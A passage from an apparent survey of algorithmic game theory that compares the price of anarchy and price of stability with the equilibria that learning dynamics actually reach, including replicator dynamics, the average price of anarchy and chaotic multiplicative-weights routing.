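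In the second game, player 1's only choice is a resource worth 1, and player 2 can choose that resource or another worth 0.4. With $f(2)=0$, player 2 takes the second resource, which gives the optimal welfare of 1.4. With $f(2)=1/2$, player 2 gets more by sharing the first resource, so the only equilibrium has a welfare of 1. Rewarding players for sharing therefore removes the good equilibrium in this game, although it removes the bad one in the first game.

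Over all games of this kind, the best possible price of anarchy is $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, and any rule that achieves it has the same price of stability. Any rule with a price of stability of 1 has a price of anarchy of at least 2. This conflict comes from the players' limited information. Ramaswamy and colleagues designed rules that achieve a price of anarchy of 1.58 and a price of stability of 1 together if the players also know roughly the value of the most valuable resource that nobody has picked.

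The worst case may also be rare. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, generated 18,000 random covering games with two to six players and two to nine resources. They set each player's utility equal to the player's marginal contribution to welfare, which corresponds to $f(2)=0$ above. Every equilibrium of these games provably has at least half the optimal welfare. On average, a game's worst equilibrium had about 95 per cent of the optimal welfare, and the average over a game's equilibria was about 98 per cent. The lowest value they found was 51.5 per cent.

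In 8,353 of these games all equilibria were equally good, often because there were more players than resources. In the other 9,647 the two averages were about 91 and 96 per cent. The games were small and their values uniformly random, so the percentages may differ in a particular application, but they do show that a guarantee of one half is a poor estimate of typical performance under this rule.

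### Finding and learning a good equilibrium

If good equilibria exist, a planner might try to compute one and recommend it. The potential-function proof does not provide a practical method, because it starts from the optimum, which may itself be hard to find, and the sequence of improving moves can be exponentially long. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a fair cost-sharing game has a pure equilibrium below a given cost. (An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.)

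Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to find, but those with high welfare are not. In *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, Barman and Ligett (2015) studied games that have many players but can be described briefly, for example by a network and its cost functions. They proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether such a game has a coarse correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one.

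Their proof starts from a game with $n$ players in which it is hard to decide whether any outcome has a welfare of at least $V$. They change the payoffs so that each player receives an equal share of the welfare, and give everyone an extra "safe" strategy:

- a player who is the only one to play safe receives $V/n$;
- if several play safe, each of them receives $\delta/n$, where $\delta$ is below $V$ but at least $V/n$;
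- whenever anyone plays safe, those who do not receive nothing.

If everyone plays safe, the outcome is an equilibrium with welfare $\delta$. No coarse correlated equilibrium is worse, since each player can secure $\delta/n$ by playing safe. A better equilibrium must sometimes use outcomes of the original game, because no other outcome has welfare above $\delta$. When it does, any player could have had $V/n$ by being the only one to play safe. At least one of those original outcomes must therefore have welfare of at least $V$, or some player would do better by always playing safe. Conversely, any outcome that maximises welfare in the original game and reaches $V$ is an equilibrium of the new one. Deciding whether a better equilibrium exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether the original game has an outcome with welfare of at least $V$.

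The best and worst equilibria in this construction can differ by as much as a factor of $n$. Barman and Ligett extended the result to potential games, approximate equilibria and the objective of maximizing the worst-off player's payoff. So although no-regret players reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium quickly, no efficient algorithm can guarantee one better than the worst across all such games, unless P = NP. But for games in which each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and a short summary of everyone's choices, Barman and Ligett gave an efficient algorithm that finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with nearly the best welfare.

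With only two players, the best coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute by solving a linear program of modest size. Learning one can still be slow. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, observe that the players randomise independently in each round, so $T$ rounds of play produce a mixture of $T$ product distributions. Any correlation must come from changes in their behaviour between rounds. If each player has $n$ strategies, a weighted mixture of $n$ product distributions can reproduce any correlated distribution, but a mixture of fewer may not.

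They proved that it is NP-hard to find a nearly optimal equilibrium among mixtures of $n^{1-\gamma}$ distributions, for any constant $\gamma > 0$, when the permitted errors shrink like a power of $1/n$. Players with realistic computing power therefore need roughly $n$ rounds in the worst case to reach such an equilibrium, even if they know the whole game in advance and coordinate fully.

The proof turns the search for a large clique into a game. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Each player picks a point, and both get a payoff if their points are linked or identical, with a tiny bonus if they are identical. Extra strategies let each player exploit an opponent who picks any one point too often, so both have to spread their choices over many points. A nearly optimal equilibrium built from $T$ distributions can then be used to find a clique whose size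 is within a factor of $2T$ of the largest, and earlier work had shown that finding even a rough approximation to the largest clique is NP-hard.

If the permitted errors shrink only like a power of $1/\log n$, the evidence for hardness is weaker. That evidence depends on the conjecture that no fast algorithm can find a clique hidden in a random network. If the conjecture is true, finding a nearly optimal equilibrium among mixtures of a few distributions takes more than polynomial time, on the order of $n^{\log n}$.

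## Which equilibrium a learning process reaches

The price of anarchy and the price of stability describe the worst and best equilibria, but neither gives the probability that players end up at a bad one. That probability depends on where the players start and how they adjust to one another. Several researchers have therefore studied the equilibria that a particular learning process reaches, rather than the worst equilibrium.

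We can compare their proposals on one small game. Two players each choose A or B. Each player's cost is 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 3 if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are pure equilibria, since a player who switches alone raises their own cost to 3. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses B with probability 2/3 and has an expected cost of 7/3. With the sum of costs as the social objective, the price of stability is 1, and the price of anarchy is 2 for pure equilibria and 7/3 for mixed ones.

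### Best responses and sink equilibria

At each step of the simplest process, a randomly chosen player switches to a best response to the current outcome. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) represents this process as a graph with a point for each outcome and an arrow for each best-response move. A sink equilibrium is a set of outcomes that no arrow leaves and in which every outcome can be reached from every other by following arrows. Random best-response play ends in a sink equilibrium with probability one (*On the complexity of Nash dynamics and Sink Equilibria*, 2009), and a pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single outcome.

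Every finite game has a sink, even if it has no pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the losing player switches to the strategy that beats the winner's, and the other player is then losing. Play cycles through the six outcomes in which the players choose differently and never returns to a tie.

The social cost of a sink is the long-run average cost of random play inside it. The price of sinking is the ratio of the worst sink's social cost to the optimal social cost. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) describes it as an analogue of the price of anarchy. In the game with A and B, each matching outcome is a sink, so the price of sinking is 2.

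The price of sinking can be lower than the price of anarchy. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the winner has a cost of 0, the loser has a cost of 1, and each player has a cost of 2 after a tie. Every outcome in the sink has a summed cost of 1, which is optimal, so the price of sinking is 1. In the mixed equilibrium where both players choose uniformly at random, a tie has probability 1/3 and a summed cost of 4. The expected summed cost is 2, so the price of anarchy is at least 2.

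The price of sinking can also be much higher. In some valid utility games, $k$ players who take turns best-responding can lose a factor of at least $k$, despite a smoothness bound of 2. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) concludes that smoothness alone guarantees nothing about the price of sinking. The three-line proof assumes that each player does at least as well as they would by deviating. A best-responding player meets this condition just after moving, but the others then move, and the player may do badly until their next turn.

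Sinks are also hard to analyse. *Swim till You Sink* cites proofs that analysing them is PSPACE-hard in several families of games with short descriptions, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. When a game has several sinks, the price of sinking uses the worst one, however rarely play ends there.

### Small mistakes

If players occasionally make mistakes, they will eventually leave any equilibrium, but they leave some much more readily than others. An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run frequency does not approach zero as the probability of a mistake goes to zero.

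In logit dynamics, a common model, a randomly chosen player at each step picks each strategy with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta c}$, where $c$ is the strategy's current cost and a higher $\beta$ means less noise. In a game with a potential function $\Phi$, the long-run frequency of an outcome is then proportional to $e^{-\beta\Phi}$. In the game with A and B, the players always have the same cost, which is a potential. With $\beta = 3$, both players choose A about 95 per cent of the time and both choose B about 5 per cent of the time. As $\beta$ grows, the share of time both choose A tends to 100 per cent, so the ratio for stochastically stable outcomes is 1.

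The process selects the good equilibrium, A, because leaving it takes a costlier mistake. Leaving A by mistake raises a player's cost by 2, while leaving B raises it by only 1, and the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with its cost. A single mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, so both would be stochastically stable if all mistakes were equally likely. Selection can also be slow, since with $\beta = 10$ players at the bad equilibrium make a mistake only about once in 22,000 moves.

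*The Price of Stochastic Anarchy* (Chung, Ligett and colleagues, 2008) applied this idea to jobs that choose among machines. A job's running time depends on the machine, and the social cost is the makespan. Suppose job 1 takes time $\varepsilon$ on machine 1 and time 1 on machine 2, and job 2 takes time 1 on machine 1 and time $\varepsilon$ on machine 2. If each job uses its slow machine, each has a cost of 1. Neither gains by moving alone, since sharing a machine would raise its cost to $1+\varepsilon$. The makespan of this equilibrium is $1/\varepsilon$ times the optimum, so the ordinary price of anarchy is unbounded.

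In their model, players imitate whichever strategy served them best in recent memory, apart from rare mistakes. If both jobs switch by mistake in the same round, each has a cost of $\varepsilon$ and keeps its new machine. Leaving the good equilibrium is harder, because the jobs return to it as long as they remember the cost of $\varepsilon$. They forget it only if at least one job makes a mistake in every round for as long as the memory lasts. With a memory of more than two rounds, only the good equilibrium is stochastically stable in this example. For two players in general, the price of stochastic anarchy is 2. Chung and her co-authors also bounded it for more players, and conjectured that it grows at most in proportion to the number of machines.

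Whether noise improves the outcome can depend on how many players may move at once. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) compares logit dynamics, in which one player moves at a time, with a version in which any subset of players may move simultaneously. For jobs on $m$ identical machines, with the makespan as the objective, the price of anarchy for pure Nash equilibria is $2(1 - \frac{1}{m+1})$. When one player moves at a time, the worst stochastically stable outcome has a makespan at most 3/2 times the optimum. When any subset may move, the worst is $m$ times the optimum, which is higher than for any pure Nash equilibrium.

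Five equal jobs on three machines show why. One machine always has at least two jobs and another has at most one. All the jobs on the first may move to the second at once, since each expects to be the only one moving. The first machine is now empty, so every job may move there, which gives a makespan of 5 instead of 2. Each job has chosen a best response to the loads it saw, so no mistake was necessary. Further moves of this kind can take play from any outcome to any other, so every outcome is stochastically stable.

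In other games the schedule matters less. Penna shows that players who share the cost of parallel links select the optimum even if any subset of them may move, as long as one link is strictly the cheapest. This result covers the two-link game of the previous section, where the price of anarchy is almost $k$, but it does not extend to all networks in which players start from different points.

### Replicator dynamics and the boundary between two basins

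Multiplicative weights adjusts probabilities gradually, so the result depends on the initial probabilities. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose B in the small game. Player 1 has an expected cost of $1+2y$ from A and $3-y$ from B. In each round, the algorithm multiplies player 1's odds of choosing B, $x/(1-x)$, by $e^{\eta(3y-2)}$, where the exponent is the learning rate times the difference between the two costs. If the learning rate $\eta$ tends to zero and we measure time as $\eta$ times the number of rounds, the probabilities follow the equations

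$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(3y-2), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(3x-2).$$

These are the replicator dynamics of the game. Each player moves towards B when the other's probability of B is above 2/3, and towards A when it is below 2/3. If both start above 2/3, they end up at B, and if both start below it, they end up at A. If they start on opposite sides, the result depends on whose probability changes faster.

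Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and splitting the fractions then gives

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x} - \frac{2}{x}\right)dx = \left(\frac{1}{1-y} - \frac{2}{y}\right)dy.$$

It follows by integration that the ratio of $x^2(1-x)$ to $y^2(1-y)$ stays constant along every path. At the mixed equilibrium, where $x=y=2/3$, this ratio is 1, so any path that leads there must satisfy $x^2(1-x) = y^2(1-y)$. One solution is the diagonal $x=y$, along which the players move away from the mixed equilibrium. The other is

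$$y = \tfrac12\left(1 - x + \sqrt{1+2x-3x^2}\right),$$

a curve that runs from $(0,1)$ through $(2/3,2/3)$ to $(1,0)$. This is the boundary between the two basins of attraction. From any starting point below it, both players end up choosing A, and from any point above it, both end up choosing B. If player 1 starts at $x = 1/2$, for example, they reach A unless player 2 starts with a probability of B above about 81 per cent.

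The area below the curve is $(9+2\sqrt3\,\pi)/27$, or about 0.7364. If all starting points are equally likely, each player's average final cost is

$$0.7364 \times 1 + 0.2636 \times 2 = 1.2636.$$

The average ratio is therefore about 1.26, compared with 1 for the best equilibrium and 2 for the worst pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium does not affect the average, because only starting points on the curve lead to it and the curve has no area.

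### The average price of anarchy

In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) define the average price of anarchy as the average social cost of the equilibria, weighted by the size of their basins of attraction, divided by the optimal cost. The definition applies to any process that converges from every starting point. For replicator dynamics in the games they study, the ratio lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

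They did the calculation above for payoffs. Subtracting each cost in the small game from 3 gives payoffs of 2 for matching on A, 1 for matching on B and 0 for a mismatch. The basins are the same, but the ratio becomes $2/1.7364$, or about 1.15. If the better match is worth $w$ instead of 2, the price of anarchy grows without limit as $w$ grows, but the highest average ratio over all $w$ is between 1.15 and 1.21. When one central player has to coordinate with any number of others, the average ratio is at most 1.42.

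*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* carries out the same comparison for costs. Matching on A costs 1, matching on B costs $w$ and a mismatch costs $w+1$. (These are congestion games with affine costs, but some intercepts are negative, so the bound of 5/2 does not apply.) The worst pure equilibrium has a ratio of $w$, whereas the average ratio is always below 2. The proof uses two triangles inside the good basin. Both have corners at $(0,0)$ and at the mixed equilibrium, and the third corner is at $(1,0)$ for one and $(0,1)$ for the other. Together they cover a share $w/(w+1)$ of all starting points. Even if every other starting point led to B, the average ratio would be

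$$\frac{w}{w+1}\times 1 + \frac{1}{w+1}\times w = \frac{2w}{w+1} < 2.$$

For large $w$ the true average is far below this bound, because raising $w$ makes the bad equilibrium worse but also shrinks its basin. When $w = 100$, only about 0.03 per cent of starting points lead to B, so the average ratio is about 1.03.

In larger games, it helps to know which equilibria have a basin of positive volume. In their 2009 study of congestion games, Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos call an equilibrium weakly stable if, when any one randomising player commits to one of the strategies they use, every other randomising player remains indifferent among their own. According to Panageas and Piliouras, the 2009 study showed that every stable resting point of replicator dynamics in a congestion game is a weakly stable equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras then proved that for affine costs the dynamics converge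 from every starting point, and that all starting points except a set of zero volume lead to weakly stable equilibria.

This excludes most mixed equilibria, including the uniform one in the game with four players and six resources. In that equilibrium, each player has an expected cost of 3/2 on every resource. If one player commits to resource 2, the others have an expected cost of 7/3 on it and 4/3 elsewhere, so they are no longer indifferent. In a weakly stable equilibrium of this game, two randomising players can never use the same resource. A player also cannot use a resource that another player is certain to occupy, because the expected cost there would be at least 2, while some other resource would have an expected cost of at most 3/2. Players therefore never share a resource, and the social cost is 4, the optimum. The average price of anarchy is 1, compared with a mixed price of anarchy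 of 3/2.

Panageas and Piliouras found the same value for $n$ players and $n$ identical machines with the makespan as the objective. The mixed price of anarchy in that setting grows like $\log n/\log\log n$. If the machines have different affine costs and every player can use every machine, the average ratio is at most 3/2, and it equals 1 for all cost functions except a set of zero volume.

### Why learning moves away from the worst-case equilibrium

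The equilibrium that attains the bound of 5/2 is pure, but results about mixed equilibria may still be relevant to it because each player is exactly indifferent between two strategies, as in a mixed equilibrium. Hill and colleagues suggested that learning players may drift away from equilibria with this indifference. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that they do in the standard worst-case examples.

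In the three-player game with small and large sets of resources, let $q_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses the small set. At the bad equilibrium all three probabilities are zero. The large set's expected cost for player 1 exceeds the small set's by

$$2q_2 + 2q_3.$$

Player 1 strictly prefers its small set unless both other players are certain to choose their large sets, in which case it is indifferent. By symmetry, the same holds for each player. Under replicator dynamics, the three probabilities of choosing the small set therefore rise towards 1 from every starting point at which they are all strictly between 0 and 1, and play converges to the optimum. The price of anarchy of this game is 5/2, but its average price of anarchy is 1.

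The potential gives another view of this. As a function of the three probabilities it is

$$\Phi(q) = 12 - 2(q_1q_2 + q_1q_3 + q_2q_3).$$

The potential equals 12 at the bad equilibrium and 6 at the optimum. No combination of probabilities gives more than 12, so learning that always lowers the potential cannot approach the bad equilibrium from a point where the potential is below 12. If we allowed negative probabilities, the bad equilibrium would be a saddle, a point from which the potential rises in some directions (for example, with $q_1$ slightly positive, $q_2$ slightly negative and $q_3 = 0$) and falls in others.

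Theorem 1 of *Paradoxes* proves that the bad equilibrium is a saddle in this three-player game and in a four-player network game by Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein that also attains 5/2. In the network game, the saddle lies between the optimum and some even more congested outcomes. The theorem also shows that the bad equilibrium's basin has zero volume for learning rules that keep responding at full strength when a probability is near zero. Replicator dynamics slow down near zero, so the theorem proves only that the equilibrium is unstable under them. For the three-player game, Theorem 2 proves a stronger result, which implies that the basin has zero volume under replicator dynamics too. The same pattern probably holds for the worst cases of other cost functions, but the paper does not prove this in general.

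Theorem 4 explains why mixed equilibria of potential games are usually saddles too. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so its second derivative with respect to any one of them is zero. These second derivatives form the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the potential curves, and their sum equals the sum of the curvatures in the matrix's principal directions. The curvatures therefore add up to zero, so unless all are zero, at least one is positive and one is negative. They are all zero only if no player's choice affects another's indifference, which is the condition for weak stability.

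Players can still spend a long time near an unstable equilibrium. Suppose each of the three players initially chooses the small set with a probability of 1 per cent and uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1. They take about 260 rounds to reach 50 per cent, and the social cost stays close to 15 for much of that time. If they start at 10 per cent, they take about 25 rounds.

Excluding unstable equilibria does not improve the bound of 5/2 either. In the modified game, where each $g$ resource costs 1.1 times its load, the cost difference for player 1 becomes $2.1(q_2+q_3) - 0.1$. This is negative near the bad equilibrium, so players who start close enough return to it. The equilibrium is therefore stable, and its ratio is about 2.43. As the factor decreases from 1.1 toward 1, the equilibrium stays stable and its ratio approaches 5/2.

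Weighting equilibria by their basins makes a difference. In the modified game, fewer than 0.1 per cent of starting points lead to the bad equilibrium, and the average ratio is barely above 1. But a bad equilibrium can have a large basin. In the game with A and B, about 26 per cent of starting points lead to the bad equilibrium.

### What an average ratio depends on

The average ratio of 1.26 in that game assumes that all starting points are equally likely. If both players are instead used to B, and each starts with a probability of B drawn uniformly from between 1/2 and 1, only about 21 per cent of starting points lead to A and the average ratio rises to about 1.79. If each starts with a probability of B between 0 and 1/2, they always reach A and the ratio is 1. Without information about how play begins, there is no particular reason to treat all starting points as equally likely, and the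 assumption is unlikely to hold for players with a shared history.

The learning rule also matters. If play starts at one of the four pure outcomes, each equally likely, and one randomly chosen player at a time best-responds, the average ratio is 1.5. Players who start at a matching outcome stay there, and after a mismatch whoever moves first copies the other, so the two equilibria are equally likely.

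A no-regret guarantee does not determine which equilibrium players reach. Monnot and Piliouras designed a procedure that keeps average regret below any chosen $\varepsilon$ against arbitrary opponents, and that converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if everyone uses it. The players first try out every outcome, then communicate their costs through their choices, and then compute an equilibrium using a selection rule fixed in advance, such as choosing the one with the lowest social cost. They then play that equilibrium and test whether the others do too. If someone fails a test, they all switch to an ordinary no-regret algorithm for a while. The first stages take exponentially long, but the procedure shows that low regret is compatible with repeating either the best equilibrium or the worst.

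Average ratios also need more calculation. The game with A and B has a simple boundary between its basins because $w=2$. For general $w$, the boundary satisfies $x^w(1-x) = y^w(1-y)$, which usually has no simple solution. Panageas and Piliouras therefore had to enclose the basins between polygons to bound their areas. The average ratio also depends on which cost is set to zero, since subtracting a constant from every cost can make the ratio arbitrarily large without changing how anyone plays.

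A smoothness bound does not require this information because it holds for no-regret players whatever their starting points and algorithms. It is therefore the safer figure for a system whose users choose their own software. An operator who supplies the learning rule and has records of how users start can make a better forecast with the average ratio, but must recalculate it if the rule or the starting points change.

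## When play never settles

Weighting equilibria by their basins of attraction only makes sense if learning converges, and some learning processes never do. In those cases, the price-of-anarchy bound depends on how much regret the players have.

### Low regret in road networks

Road networks in which each driver has a negligible effect on traffic are the most favourable case, since all their equilibria have the same average travel time. In *Routing Without Regret*, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved that if the drivers in such a network have low regret, traffic is close to equilibrium on most days, whichever algorithms they use. "Close" means that the drivers' average travel time is at most a small amount $\varepsilon'$ above the average for their fastest routes in that day's traffic.

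The proof relies on the fact that swings in traffic cause regret. Let $x^t$ be the traffic on a road on day $t$, $\hat x$ its average over $T$ days and $\ell$ the road's travel time. Suppose the drivers' average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Had they split up in the average proportions every day, with each day's travel times unchanged, they would have done no better than on the best fixed routes, so they would have saved at most $\varepsilon$. The saving on a single road is

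$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\ell(x^t)-\ell(\hat x)\bigr)\bigl(x^t-\hat x\bigr).$$

This is never negative, because a road is slower when it is busier. If $\ell$ has slope at most $s$, the squared change in travel time, $(\ell(x^t)-\ell(\hat x))^2$, is at most $s$ times the product in the sum, so its average is at most $s\varepsilon$. When regret is low, travel times are nearly the same on most days, so a route that is good on average is also good on most days.

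Traffic can take a very long time to be guaranteed near equilibrium on most days. On $m$ parallel roads, multiplicative weights takes on the order of $\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ days to bring regret down to $\varepsilon$. For traffic to be within $\varepsilon'$ of equilibrium on all but a share $\varepsilon'$ of days, the proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be of order $\varepsilon'^4$, so the number of days grows like $1/\varepsilon'^8$. For $\varepsilon' = 0.1$, that factor alone is 100 million. The bound on average travel time applies much sooner. With affine travel times, the average is at most 4/3 of the optimum plus a small multiple of $\varepsilon$ as soon as regret is at most $\varepsilon$.

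The result also needs a limit on how steeply delay rises with traffic. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett give an example with two roads that have no delay until their shares of the traffic reach 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, and take time 1 above those shares. At equilibrium the traffic splits in those proportions and nobody is delayed. But no-regret drivers can keep overloading one road and then the other. Each road then takes time 1 on about half the days, and so does the average driver's trip, so nobody has much regret. On each of these days, at least a third of the drivers are delayed while the other road has no delay.

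### Two identical roads with a fixed learning rate

Drivers who use a no-regret algorithm with a fixed learning rate may not have low regret. Suppose drivers with total traffic $N$ choose between two identical roads, each with a travel time equal to its traffic raised to the power $p \ge 1$. If a share $x$ of the drivers takes the first road, the travel times are $(Nx)^p$ and $(N(1-x))^p$. An equal split is the only equilibrium and the social optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

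All drivers use multiplicative weights with the same learning rate $\eta$. Each day they multiply the odds of choosing the first road, $x/(1-x)$, by $e^{-\eta d}$, where $d$ is the first road's travel time minus the second's. With $a = \eta N^p$, the share on the following day is

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{x_t + (1-x_t)\,e^{a\left[x_t^p-(1-x_t)^p\right]}}.$$

The parameter $a$ is the effective step size. It combines how strongly drivers react to a given delay with how long the delays can get.

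Consider a small imbalance, $x_t = 1/2+\delta$. The logarithm of the odds is about $4\delta$, and the update subtracts about $a\,p\,2^{2-p}\,\delta$ from it. The next day's imbalance is therefore about

$$\left(1 - \frac{ap}{2^p}\right)\delta.$$

The imbalance shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between $-1$ and 1, which happens when $a$ is below $2^{p+1}/p$. Above this threshold, drivers overreact so strongly that the imbalance switches sides and grows each day.

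For $p=1$ the threshold is 4. With $a = 5.49$ and 45 per cent of drivers initially on the first road, the share over the next seven days is about 59, 35, 73, 18, 88, 10 and 90 per cent. It then alternates between about 10 and 90 per cent.

To find such an orbit for any $p$, let the share alternate between $\sigma$ and $1-\sigma$. One update must then turn the odds upside down, which requires

$$a = \frac{2\ln\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}{(1-\sigma)^p-\sigma^p}.$$

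Theorem 12 of *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that, above the threshold, almost every starting point leads to a single orbit of this kind. The share returns to its old value after two days only if the two changes in the log-odds cancel. They cancel only if the second day's share is one minus the first's, which rules out any other two-day cycle. A standard result about continuous maps of an interval then shows that play approaches either this orbit or the equal split. But the equal split repels nearby points, so play reaches it only by landing on it exactly, and only countably many starting points do that.

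The social cost is the same on both days of the cycle. Divided by the optimum, it is $2^p\left[\sigma^{p+1}+(1-\sigma)^{p+1}\right]$. For $p=1$ this gives:

| Effective step size $a$ | Shares on the first road | Average cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 50% every day | 1 |
| 4.62 | 20% and 80% | 1.36 |
| 5.49 | 10% and 90% | 1.64 |
| 9.38 | 1% and 99% | 1.96 |

As $a$ grows, $\sigma$ tends to zero and the ratio tends to $2^p$, because nearly all the drivers crowd onto one road and then move together to the other. The limit is 2 for $p=1$, compared with a worst-case equilibrium ratio of 4/3 for affine travel times. For $p=10$ it is 1,024, compared with about 3.5 for polynomials of that degree with nonnegative coefficients.

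### Chaos on unequal roads

Play on identical roads is inefficient but easy to predict. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, had already found the two-day cycle for $p=1$, and showed that chaos can arise when the roads differ. Let the travel times be $\alpha N x$ and $\beta N(1-x)$, so that the equilibrium share on the first road is $b = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The equilibrium is unstable when

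$$(\alpha+\beta)\,\eta N > \frac{2}{b(1-b)}.$$

When $\alpha=\beta=1$, this threshold is again 4. If $b \neq 1/2$ and traffic is heavy enough, the process has cycles of every length and is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. There is then an uncountable set of starting points such that paths from any two different points in the set repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

*Paradoxes* contains a short example with a different learning rule. Each day, the share of traffic on the first road changes by the second road's travel time minus the first's. The second road always takes time 2/3. The first takes $2x/3$ when its share $x$ is at most 0.7, and above that its travel time rises by 5 per unit of traffic. At a share of 0.1, the first road is faster by 0.6, so its share rises to 0.7. At 0.7 it is faster by 0.2, so its share rises to 0.9. At 0.9 it is slower by 0.8, so its share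 returns to 0.1. This is a cycle of length three, and Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with such a cycle is chaotic.

Even when a game is chaotic in this sense, a typical starting point may not lead to chaotic play. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, report that if $b$ is a fraction $k/n$ in lowest terms and the step size is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of length $n$. At more moderate step sizes they found more varied behaviour, including cycles of four and six days in the same game, so the long-run average cost depends on where play starts. They also show how to calculate the long-run averages of social cost and regret from how often play visits each share, even when individual days are unpredictable.

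The average share always converges to the equilibrium share $b$, even while daily traffic swings between extremes. Each day the update subtracts $(\alpha+\beta)\eta N(x_t-b)$ from the logarithm of the odds. That logarithm remains bounded because the shares eventually stay away from 0 and 1, so the average of $x_t-b$ must tend to zero. The two roads therefore have equal average travel times, as they would in equilibrium, so these averages alone can't show whether the drivers have reached it.

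The social cost depends on the variance of the shares around $b$. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average social cost, divided by the optimum, is

$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)}.$$

A share with mean $b$ has a variance of at most $b(1-b)$, so with two roads of this kind the ratio never exceeds 2.

### Why this does not contradict the repeated-play theorem

The repeated-play theorem bounds the average cost of players whose regret vanishes, but these drivers' regret does not vanish. For two linear roads, Chotibut and colleagues found that each driver's average regret tends to $(\alpha+\beta)N\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$. When the roads are identical and the share of drivers on each alternates between 10 and 90 per cent, a driver's average travel time is $0.82N$, because nine tenths of the drivers are on the crowded road each day. A driver who always used the same road would average $0.5N$.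 Average regret therefore stays at $0.32N$ a day.

For any $p$, as the step size grows, the average travel time tends to $N^p$ and the average time on a fixed road tends to $N^p/2$. In this limit, a driver who ignored what they had learned and always took the same road would halve their travel time.

The theorem still holds with its regret term included. For affine travel times, the average cost per driver is at most 4/3 of the sum of the optimum and the regret. In the cycle between 10 and 90 per cent, the bound is $\tfrac43(0.5+0.32)N$, or about $1.09N$, and the actual cost is $0.82N$.

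Multiplicative weights is a no-regret algorithm only if the learning rate is small enough for the horizon, because the bound on its average regret includes a term $\eta/8$ that does not shrink with time. The bound assumes costs between 0 and 1, so we measure travel times in units of the longest possible one, $N^p$. The learning rate then becomes $a$ and the term becomes $a/8$. At the threshold for $p=1$, this term allows an average regret of half the longest possible travel time.

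### Which step sizes are realistic

Chotibut and colleagues argue that having drivers, or the software that directs them, learn more slowly can take too long to help. Suppose the roads are identical, $p=1$, $N=1{,}000$ and the learning rate on day $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$. The effective step size is then $1{,}000/\sqrt t$, which stays above 4 for 62,500 days, or about 171 years. If traffic also grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, the effective step size never falls.

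*Paradoxes* also objects to the usual practice of scaling costs to lie between 0 and 1. In a city, a cost of 1 would be the delay if every driver took the same road, which might be hundreds of hours, so a regret of 0.01 could still mean several hours a day. The paper adds that drivers would need to know the total traffic and how steeply delays rise to choose a safe learning rate, whereas real drivers react to the delays they experience.

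How demanding this is depends on $p$. A learning rate at 1 per cent of the threshold halves a small imbalance in about 34 days, so with $p=1$ a wide range of rates is both safe and reasonably fast. But with $p=10$, doubling the traffic multiplies $a$ by 1,024, which puts even that rate above the threshold.

Steep delays cause another problem, because the threshold only guarantees convergence from small imbalances. For $p=10$ the threshold is about $a=205$, but the formula for the two-day cycle has solutions from about $a=9.4$ upwards. Convergence near the equilibrium is fastest at half the threshold, $a=102.4$. Even there, drivers converge to an equal split if 40 per cent of them start on one road, but if 30 per cent do, nearly all of them end up switching roads every day.

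On the other side of the dispute, *Routing in an Uncertain World* (2022) studies an interface that recommends routes using only the costs it has observed. With methods based on exponential weights, traffic converges to equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, which is the best possible order when travel times fluctuate at random. The paper also proposes an adaptive method that needs no prior knowledge of the network and reaches a rate of $1/T^2$ when travel times do not fluctuate. The adaptive method answers the objection about unknown parameters when one operator directs the traffic, but not when drivers choose their own rules. Bielawski and colleagues, who study the unstable regime, concede that a very large learning rate is "not always the proper choice in applications".

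Evidence from real systems is thin. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices chose among 3 wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant for players who observe only their own costs failed to settle, and did worse than simple greedy rules. For road traffic, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports an estimate for Singapore in which the upper bound on the price of anarchy is between 1.11 and 1.22. If that figure reflects how commuters travel, it rules out near-total alternation between routes. But on two identical linear roads, a ratio of 1.22 would still allow each road's share of traffic to swing daily between 27 and 73 per cent.

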